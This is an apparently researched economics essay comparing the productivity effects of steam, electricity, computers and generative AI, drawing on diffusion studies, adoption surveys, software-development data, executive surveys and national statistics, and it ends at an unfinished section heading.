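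In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured the gains from computers over different lengths of time, using 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, growth in a firm's computer stock raised its output by about as much as the computers cost, so total factor productivity did not rise. Over five to seven years, computers' contribution to output was up to five times as large. They concluded that computers bring most of their benefit through slower changes in the firm, such as new procedures, training and dealings with suppliers.

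These studies are the best evidence for the slow-transition account, but they have weaknesses. Well-managed firms may buy more computers, decentralise more and also be more productive for reasons unrelated to either. Errors in records of computer stocks distort comparisons over one year more than comparisons over seven, so the estimates would be somewhat higher over longer periods even if firms had learned nothing. All the firms were large, and large firms have more money to spend on reorganisation.

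If every American firm had moved from neither practice to both between 1995 and 2004, the 5 percent gain would have raised annual total factor productivity growth by a little over half a percentage point. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that this growth rate rose by 0.65 points between 1973–95 and 1995–98. Reorganisation could therefore explain much of the revival only if nearly every firm had reorganised after 1995, which is unlikely because the survey found that many had already done so by then.

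### The productivity J-curve

If reorganisation is expensive and takes years, it also distorts the statistics. National accounts record a firm's new computers as investment, but mostly leave out the new skills and procedures its employees develop, like the training in the chair workshop. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the resulting errors. In the model, measured productivity growth is too low while firms build up this uncounted capital, and too high later, when they benefit from it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its true level, roughly in the shape of a J.

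Suppose a firm's only recorded input is 100,000 hours of work a year at $100 an hour. In year 1 it sells $10 million of goods, and its measured total factor productivity is indexed to 100. In years 2 and 3 it spends 10,000 hours a year redesigning its work around computers. Its sales fall to $9 million a year, but it also builds new procedures worth $1 million a year, valued at cost. From year 4 everyone returns to production, and the new procedures add $500,000 a year to sales, a 25 percent return on the $2 million invested. Assume that the firm would earn the same return on any other investment and that the procedures do not wear out.

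| Year | Recorded sales | Uncounted output (new procedures) | Uncounted input (services of the procedures) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | $10.5m | 0 | $0.5m | 105 | 100 |

True productivity here is sales plus new procedures, divided by wages plus the services of the procedures. In year 2 it is ($9m + $1m) ÷ $10m, and in year 4 it is $10.5m ÷ ($10m + $0.5m), so it never changes. But a statistician who can see only sales and hours records a fall of 10 percent in year 2 and a rise of nearly 17 percent in year 4. In general,

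true growth = measured growth + rise in uncounted investment − rise in the services of uncounted capital,

with each term as a percentage of output. Of the 15-point jump in year 4, 10 points come from workers returning to ordinary production and 5 from the return on an investment that nobody recorded.

The gain in labour productivity from year 1 to year 4 is real, because each hour brings in 5 percent more sales. Only total factor productivity is overstated. If the computers had also made the firm more efficient, measured total factor productivity would include both that gain and the overstatement. With sales of $11 million in year 4, it would be 110, while the true figure would be about 105.

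To apply this to the whole economy, economists need to know how much uncounted capital accompanies each dollar of computers, and they estimate it from the stock market. In the late 1990s, Erik Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang found that an extra dollar of computer capital in a large firm went with up to ten dollars of extra market value, with no comparable pattern for ordinary equipment. Investors would not pay ten dollars for a dollar's worth of computers, so Brynjolfsson and Yang attributed most of the difference to the software, training and procedures around them.

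Using stock-market values in a similar way, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures once uncounted capital related to hardware and software is included. By this estimate, official growth had been too low on balance up to then, because American firms were adding to their uncounted computer-related capital so fast that the later overshoot had not yet cancelled the earlier shortfall. The invented firm is in the same position in years 2 and 3, when its uncounted investment is still larger than the return on it.

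The estimate is large, but it explains only a little of the slowdown. If the 15.9 percent had built up evenly from 1973 to 2017, it would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, whereas growth in total factor productivity had fallen by nearly two points. The method also relies on how investors value firms, so it could count other things as reorganisation. Investors may value a firm with many computers highly because it has little competition, or because they are overoptimistic, as many were in the late 1990s.

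Some economists have argued that computers caused the slowdown of the 1970s because firms spent so much effort learning to use them. Oliner and Sichel describe this view as controversial. Samuel Kortum questioned whether the costs of learning were large enough, and Andreas Hornstein showed that the theoretical result depends heavily on how a model represents learning. Sichel's arithmetic also gives reason for doubt. Computers earned around 1 percent of income at the time, so the uncounted effort that went with them would have had to be many times larger than spending on the machines to slow growth in the entire economy by two percentage points.

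### What a long transition leaves unexplained

The delay account fits the timing of the revival fairly well, but it does not explain why the revival ended so soon. If computers were like electric power, the gains should have lasted. By David and Abramovitz's estimates, total factor productivity kept growing at about 1.45 percent a year for nearly four decades after the surge of the 1920s. The computer revival ended within ten years. Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, noted that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 percent in 2005–21. The financial crisis cannot explain the slowdown, which began several years before the crisis started in 2007.

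Specialists did not predict the productivity slowdown that began around 2005. In 2008 Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh noted that information technology had mattered less since the dot-com crash of 2000, but still projected that American productivity would grow about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade. Actual growth was far lower. The J-curve could explain the slowdown, since a new round of uncounted investment would lower measured growth again. Some economists now make that argument about AI, but it would do little to explain the slowdown in 2005, when few firms were investing in AI.

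The gains were also concentrated in fewer industries than we would expect from the delay account. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in nearly every group of manufacturing industries. In the late 1990s, Jorgenson and Stiroh traced much of the faster growth in total factor productivity to the industries that made computers, chips and other high-technology equipment. Finance and other services, which used computers most heavily, continued to lag. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that progress in making computers had made the industries that used them more efficient, although they acknowledged that poor measures of service output might hide some gains.

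Their data stop in 1998, and other research reached a different result. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that industries that used computers intensively had larger gains in output per hour than others. Virtually all of the national speed-up came from industries that made information technology or used it heavily. The two results are compatible, because new equipment can raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity. But electrification raised both at the same time across nearly all of manufacturing.

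The case for delayed gains is weakest in manufacturing, the subject of the book that Solow reviewed. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared American manufacturing industries that invested heavily in information technology with industries that invested less. Outside computer making, it found some sign of faster productivity growth in the heavy investors, depending on the measure, but none after the late 1990s. In some of these industries, output per worker rose only because employment fell faster than output. A successful reorganisation should usually raise output, because more efficient firms can cut their prices and sell more. Competition from Chinese imports may have shrunk some of these industries regardless of any gains from computers. Still, most of these manufacturers had owned computers for decades, so it is hard to argue that they only needed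 more time.

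## Do newer technologies spread faster, and is AI the fastest yet?

Electric power took about 40 years to speed up American productivity growth, and computers took about 24, counting from the microprocessor. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) put the lag for steam at about 80 years. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimated that steam added very little to British growth before 1830 and added most between 1850 and 1875.

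In 1830, when steam first supplied as much power as water in Britain, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Water power was still cheaper for many jobs because Watt's engine ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but these did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. By mid-century, a high-pressure engine needed about 40 percent as much coal as Watt's to produce the same power. Crafts attributes the delay to the primitive state of science, which made engineers slow to understand what steam could do. British mill owners were therefore waiting mostly for a better engine, whereas American factory owners in 1905 could already buy good motors but had yet to rebuild their factories around them.

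Railways used the same technology and spread much faster. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital in its railways equalled 30 percent of a year's national output.

Three cases, at 80, 40 and 24 years, are too few to establish that lags are getting shorter, and each figure depends on its start date. The first lag would be longer if counted from Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, which were in use before Watt's. Economists have assembled much larger samples of when technologies arrive in a country and how much people there use them.

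### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

The 45-year average lag that Comin and Hobijn estimated does not come from a list of arrival dates. They inferred each date from yearly records of use, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its telephones. In their model, a technology reaches a country as a series of ever better versions, and the first few versions raise use far more than later ones do. Use therefore grows quickly after arrival and then slows in a predictable way. Leaving out an adjustment for income per person, their equation is

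log of use = a constant for the country + log of national income + a common trend + c × log(years since arrival).

The last term adds c ÷ (years since arrival) to the yearly growth of use. If this extra growth halves over ten years, the technology must have arrived ten years before the period began, because 1/20 is half of 1/10. If it falls by only a tenth over those ten years, the technology must have arrived 90 years before the period began, because 1/100 is nine tenths of 1/90.

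The method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These lags range from 25 to 171 years, counted from an American patent of 1788. The ships arrived later in Japan than in Argentina, but Japan went on to use more of them. The method can separate arrival time from amount of use because timing affects the curve's bend and use affects its height.

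Comin and Hobijn first fitted the curve to American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that c and the common trend were the same everywhere. That assumption works badly for telegraphs and passenger railways, which declined in the United States before they declined elsewhere. Comin and Hobijn dropped nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because they put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. If the method also dated some arrivals too late, those estimates stayed in, so the 45-year average may be somewhat too long.

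They found that a technology invented ten years later than another arrived, on average, 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before digital technology. They noted that the speed-up cannot continue forever.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller speed-up for AI in rich countries than this trend suggests. First, the average lag for a new technology includes only the countries it has already reached, which leaves out the slowest adopters. The telegraph is old enough for a country to show a 100-year lag, but the internet is not. Second, much of the speed-up happened in poor countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated that lags shrank by 1.2 percent for each later year of invention in developing economies and by 0.7 percent in advanced ones. Over a century of inventions,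 this cuts the lag by about 70 percent in developing economies and by half in advanced ones.

Their estimates for individual technologies also show that recent inventions do not always spread quickly.

| Technology | Year the count starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
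| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power took longer to spread than electricity. Different start dates explain some of this, since the count for solar power begins with a cell at Bell Labs and the count for 4G with a commercial launch in Norway. But 4G was also an upgrade to networks that phone companies already ran, while solar and wind power needed new generating equipment and electric cars needed places to charge. The average time to spread has probably fallen partly because more of the recent technologies are digital and run on equipment already in place.

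### Earlier arrival, unequal use

Poor countries need not catch up with rich ones even if new technologies reach them sooner. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, extending the method to measure how intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. Differences in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed over two centuries, but differences in intensity widened. On average, non-Western countries used these technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. The average country's intensity of use was about 83 percent of the Western level for cotton spindles, one of the oldest technologies in the sample, and about 47 percent for the internet.

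Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the spread of technology accounts for three quarters of this widening. The most important factor in the nineteenth century was that technologies arrived late in non-Western countries, while in the twentieth it was that those countries used them less. The model's measure of how intensively a country uses a technology includes every factor specific to that technology and country, from taxes to a shortage of roads, so it shows the size of the gap in use but not its cause.

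Fink, Menéndez and Raffo found that the gap between developing and advanced countries had closed for mobile networks, and that developing countries were even 35 percent ahead in 4G. But they counted the people who live within reach of a signal, which is a poor measure of how much people use their phones.

AI has arrived almost everywhere at once, but its use is already unequal. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 in Singapore, 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. These figures cover one company's product and don't adjust for income, so they probably exaggerate the gap by Comin and Mestieri's standard. Rich countries also differ. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that American workers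 and firms were well ahead of European ones in using AI. They traced much of the difference to the kinds of workers and firms in each country, and found that AI use was also associated with management practices and with whether firms encouraged it.

### AI against the computer and the internet

Esposito and Zhang also compare the gaps between the stages they date. They count fourteen years from breakthrough to first usable product for electricity, and six each for computing and AI. Computing and AI then each took about four years to go from first product to mass standard. But if Pearl Street counts as electricity's first usable product, it came only three years after Edison's lamp of 1879, which is faster than the six years for computing and AI.

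The next stage is use at work, for which the best American source on AI is a quarterly survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the share of workers who use generative AI at work rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. The share of all adults under 65 who use it for any purpose rose from 45 to 62 percent. Computer use at work was about 45 percent in 1993, and a government survey put internet use at work at 42 percent in 2001. The next table shows how long each technology took to reach that level from three possible starting points.

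| Count starts from | Computers | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or breakthrough | 22 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 18 years (1983) | 13½ years (AlexNet, 2012) |
| First usable product | 16 years (first mass-market PCs, 1977) | 6 years (commercial opening, 1995) | 7 years (GPT-2, 2019) |
| Mass-market product | 12 years (IBM PC, 1981) | 6 years (same date) | 3½ years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

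Comin and Mestieri use 1983 as the internet's invention year, and the other dates come from Esposito and Zhang. Generative AI spread faster than the computer in every row. It spread faster than the internet in two rows and slightly slower in the middle one, where its count begins with GPT-2.

The fairest way to compare how fast people take up technologies once they can get them is to count from the date each reached the mass market. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses this starting point. Appel and colleagues, who cite that paper, say the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. By this measure AI is the fastest of the three, but it leads the internet by only a few years.

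AI has also spread quickly at home. Esposito and Zhang, counting from GPT-2, find that 39 to 45 percent of American adults used AI at home in the fifth and sixth years. The internet reached the same share of households in year five, personal computers in year 22 and electricity in year 26. This comparison probably understates AI's speed, because a whole household counts as connected even if only one member goes online. By the second quarter of 2026, 54.8 percent of working-age adults used generative AI outside work, up from 45.9 percent a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*).

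Firms are further behind, and their measured adoption depends heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau asked businesses with employees whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17 percent, rising to 24 percent by October 2026. The new wording thus added seven points in one month, as many as adoption added over the next eleven, so joining the two series would show a boom that did not happen. Adoption grew by about 3 points a year under the old question and between 7 and 8 under the new one, but relative to its starting level it grew more slowly under the new question, at about 45 percent a year against about 60.

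### How much do people use AI?

In these figures, a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 27 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent had used it every workday.

The share of working time gives a fuller picture. In early 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint reported, from the same survey, that generative AI was involved in 4.1 percent of American work hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent by mid-2025. About 36 percent of workers were using it at the time of the second figure, if adoption rose steadily from 31 percent in November 2024 to 41 percent a year later. The average user then worked with AI for

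5.7% ÷ 36% ≈ 16% of their hours,

or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. On the same assumption, roughly half of the rise since late 2024 came from new users and half from heavier use. Executives used it much less. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his co-authors found that they spent only about an hour and a half a week on it.

Use is also broad but shallow across tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the Washington Center's report, linked the survey to detailed lists of job tasks. In 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of tasks, at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of these cases fewer than half did. Some people used it for many more tasks than others who did similar work. Economists' measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI explained only about half of the variation among workers. If the technology were the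 main limit, people in the same job should use it about equally, so the differences suggest that many workers could already be using it more.

The figures above can't be used to rank AI against the computer or the internet on this measure, because they record whether people used those technologies at work, not for how long. Electric power allows a rough comparison. Motors supplied about a tenth of factory power around 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line and 22 years after Pearl Street. Generative AI reached 5.7 percent of work hours six years after GPT-2 and less than three years after ChatGPT. The two spread at a similar speed if counted from Niagara and GPT-2, but AI is far ahead if counted from Pearl Street and ChatGPT. Motor capacity and assisted hours are also very different units, and an hour counts in full even if AI only checked one email.

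The gap between trying ChatGPT and using it regularly appears outside work too. A 2024 survey cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that 35.5 percent of respondents used generative AI outside work, but only 18 percent had used ChatGPT in the past week. The paper itself uses home web browsing records, which show actual visits rather than what people remember. These records miss phone apps and office computers, so they undercount total use.

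The revenue of AI companies is a better guide to heavy use, because customers usually pay more when they use more. Federal Reserve staff (Carollo and colleagues) report that this revenue has grown extremely fast, and that AI model makers now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Revenue doesn't count the use of free versions or of models that people download and run themselves, though downloaded models still seem to matter little in the United States. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used such models. Revenue can also grow quickly even if most firms use AI lightly, because a few customers can do most of the spending.

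### Why AI can spread so quickly

Appel and colleagues attribute the speed to AI's usefulness, its use of existing digital infrastructure, and its ease of use, since people can type or speak to it without special training. They work for a company that sells AI, so they have a reason to stress its usefulness. The infrastructure explanation fits the historical record well. Before the First World War, a factory that wanted electric power usually had to build its own generators, and a family that wanted a computer in 1981 had to buy one. Most people who tried ChatGPT in 2022 already owned a phone or computer and had an internet connection.

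The internet had some of the same advantage. In 2001, only about half of American workers used a computer at work, and 42 percent used the internet there, so the internet had reached most of the people who could easily use it within six years of its commercial opening. AI began with many more such people. Workers can also start using AI before their employers decide whether to adopt it. Esposito and Zhang note that firms also trailed workers in adopting electricity and the personal computer.

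Existing devices make it easy to start using AI, but they help less with intensive use. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect Claude to their own software and found signs that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right information about the firm. Some companies may have to reorganise their data and procedures first, and the need for this kind of complementary investment also delayed the gains from computers.

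Heavy use of AI also requires suppliers to build new infrastructure. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Esposito and Zhang. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has risen sharply, as have prices for inputs such as memory chips. They say these prices may rise further for a time because demand is growing faster than manufacturers can add capacity.

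## Has generative AI raised productivity yet?

Generative AI has spread quickly, but most people still use it for a small part of their work. Productivity gains should therefore appear first in individual tasks, then in the firms that use AI most, and last in national statistics. So far researchers have found large gains on some tasks, much smaller gains in finished products and whole firms, and no clear effect on overall US productivity. Economists disagree about whether larger gains will follow.

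### Single tasks

An early study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond became a standard example of a productivity gain from AI. It covered agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant before ChatGPT existed. The agents became about 14 percent more productive on average, but novices gained much more and the most experienced agents gained little. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (Frey 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*) points out that the work was standardised, so the answers were easy to check and the assistant could quickly spread good methods.

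Experiments with chatbots found similar or larger gains. Mint cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time needed for writing tasks by nearly 40 percent, and a study in which management consultants became 12 to 25 percent more productive on realistic assignments. It also cites a review that found average gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed down experienced programmers in a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

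That result is now out of date, and METR (2026) has struggled to replace it. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals range from a sizeable time saving to a 9 percent increase in time taken.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task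 took.

If developers withhold tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, which comes to 4.8 of the 20 hours, or 24 percent. If she withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial records a saving of only 10 percent. METR therefore thinks that AI probably speeds up these developers more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

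Asking people how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind how badly people had misjudged their own speed before.

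### From writing code to releasing software

Faster work on one task raises output only if the next stages can keep up. Software is a good place to test this because programmers leave a detailed record of each stage. They save changes in small batches called commits, then submit a larger set as a pull request, which others check before it joins the main program. Eventually they publish a release that people can install.

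In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

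He and colleagues credit AI with only part of this increase. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also an unusually good setting for AI because it did not limit employees' spending on the tools. The researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

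The increase does not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers. Spending on the main AI tool also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in code repositories (where a project's files are stored) created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This resembles the contrast between factories designed for electric motors and steam-age factories converted to use them. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and tools, so their age may not explain the difference.

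The extra code put pressure on reviewers. Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company responded mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also commented less and more often approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not capture slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

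In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software development through to release. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

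| Measure of activity | Multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing code and managing releases. Part of the drop at the top of the table may arise because AI can write longer code than a person would. The comparison with the previous year could also reflect other changes in programming, although the researchers found no similar effect among developers who adopted non-AI tools.

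More releases have not yet led people to use more software. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. New apps have increased broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Neither data set includes software that companies write for their own use, which could be valuable without appearing in a store.

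*Who Is Using AI to Code?*, a study in the journal *Science*, found a smaller gain. According to its data record (2026), AI writes about 29 percent of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, but this has raised programmers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6 percent. Much of the AI-written code probably replaced code that people would have written themselves.

### What executives report

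*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 89 percent said AI had not affected sales per employee at their firm over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. Many press accounts instead cite "over 80 percent", from the abstract of the February version, but the body of that version also gives 89 percent.

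The executives chose among five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On this scale, AI raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Only 11 percent of firms reported any effect, so the average among those firms was about 2.6 percent.

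The same executives expect more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Americans expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent, the British 1.9 percent, and Germans and Australians 0.9 percent each. Even so, 60 percent of firms expect no effect, and the average predicted productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year.

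Yotzov and colleagues defend these predictions by showing that executives in the same panels have been good at forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But forecasting sales is easier than working out how much of a change in sales is due to AI, because executives can check a sales forecast against the accounts a year later, but the accounts don't show what AI contributed.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Their later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), reports that American executives see positive effects on productivity, but that measured gains lag behind perceived ones. The executives' gains came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. METR's programmers also overestimated their gains, so the perceived figures are probably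 too high.

### The national figures

American output per hour grew 2.2 percent in 2025, according to the first official estimate, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth since the current business cycle began in late 2019 at 2.2 percent a year, well above the 1.3 percent of 2005–15 but below the 2.8 percent of the computer revival. Quarterly growth varies much more. It was 5.2 percent at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau first estimated 2.8 percent for the fourth quarter, but had lowered this to 1.8 percent by May.

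Brynjolfsson thinks firms are starting to get the J-curve's gains from years of uncounted reorganisation. Employment figures give this view some support. Mint reports that the American economy grew 2.2 percent in 2025 while the number of jobs grew only 0.1 percent, so each worker seems to have produced more. But output and employment growth have differed by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

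The timing is a bigger problem for this view. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. ChatGPT was only weeks old when the acceleration began, so hardly any firm could have reorganised around it. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, though they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects.

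Some economists give more weight to investment. According to Mint, Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for about 90 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. His estimate doesn't subtract imported chips and computers, so it overstates the contribution. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that imports offset much of this investment in some quarters. The remaining growth comes from building AI infrastructure, and it would appear in the figures even if nobody became more productive by using AI.

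Tighter immigration policy could also raise measured productivity. Mint notes that it has reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. If 95 of 100 workers each produce $100 an hour and the other five each produce $40, the average is $97. If two of those five leave, the average rises to about $98.20, a gain of more than 1 percent, even though no individual worker produces more. The actual effect depends on how many people left, which Mint doesn't report.

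The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a total factor productivity series that corrects for some of these distortions. It subtracts the contribution of new equipment and adjusts for how hard firms work their people and machines. Frey cites year-on-year growth of only 0.2 percent from this source, although he calls it labour productivity. Mint also describes underlying growth as close to zero.

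Near-zero growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that J-curve gains are already arriving, because those gains should raise measured total factor productivity. It better fits the earlier part of the J-curve, when uncounted investment makes productivity look too low, but it would also fit an economy in which AI has had little effect. In *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, called AI's effect on productivity growth uncertain and said that transformations take time.

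If AI were already raising national productivity, the industries that can use it most should be pulling ahead. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries and found that output per hour has grown fastest in the group most exposed to AI, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the groups' trends have been fairly steady over time, so this faster growth is not a sign that AI is raising productivity.

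A rough calculation shows how small the effect should be at present. The share of American work hours that involve generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. If AI makes that work 15 to 30 percent more efficient, output per hour rises by

1.6% × 0.15 ≈ 0.24% to 1.6% × 0.30 ≈ 0.48%.

Mint gives a range of 0.25 to 0.5 points for the past year but says this is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. The Bureau revised a single quarter's figure by more than this, although quarterly rates are noisier than annual ones. National statistics might therefore not show AI's contribution even if every task-level study were right.

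### Frey's verification argument

Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did, even though he thinks that it works well on many tasks. Computers, he argues, made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A researcher who found an article online got the same article that the library held. A spreadsheet could pass on somebody's bad data, but it did not invent arithmetic. AI produces the writing, analysis or code itself, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Somebody who is accountable for the result therefore has to check it, which takes expert knowledge that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the cost of this checking a "verification tax":

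net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent making sure it is right.

A lawyer who needs five hours to write a memo might get a draft from AI within minutes. She saves nearly four hours if she can check it in an hour, but she may save nothing if she must look up every case and rebuild the reasoning. Frey cites a failure at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion with invented citations that the opposing lawyers discovered.

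Frey adds that the tax rises when AI systems act on their own, because an agent that wrongly moves money or deletes a database does more harm than a faulty paragraph. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, they will eventually have fewer experts who can check AI output. He thinks firms need audit trails, records of where claims came from, and clear legal standards for checking, but he expects institutions to develop these much more slowly than AI companies release models.

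The evidence from software partly supports Frey. Review became the bottleneck within a year at the company He and colleagues studied, and Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrink at the stages where people must approve the work. Frey's explanation also fits the call centre, where agents could judge an answer at a glance.

But Frey's other main piece of evidence is METR's first trial, which METR no longer regards as a guide to current tools. His argument also assumes that people must do the checking. He and colleagues describe a company that handed much of the checking to AI, and the share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, at least in the short term. Organisations also reviewed work before AI, and a partner at a law firm would have read a junior's memo anyway, so only the extra checking counts as a tax. Frey's argument is strongest for work in which errors are serious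 and stay hidden for a long time, and much weaker for work that a test can confirm within seconds. AI systems can run many such tests themselves.

### Slow adjustment or limited ability?

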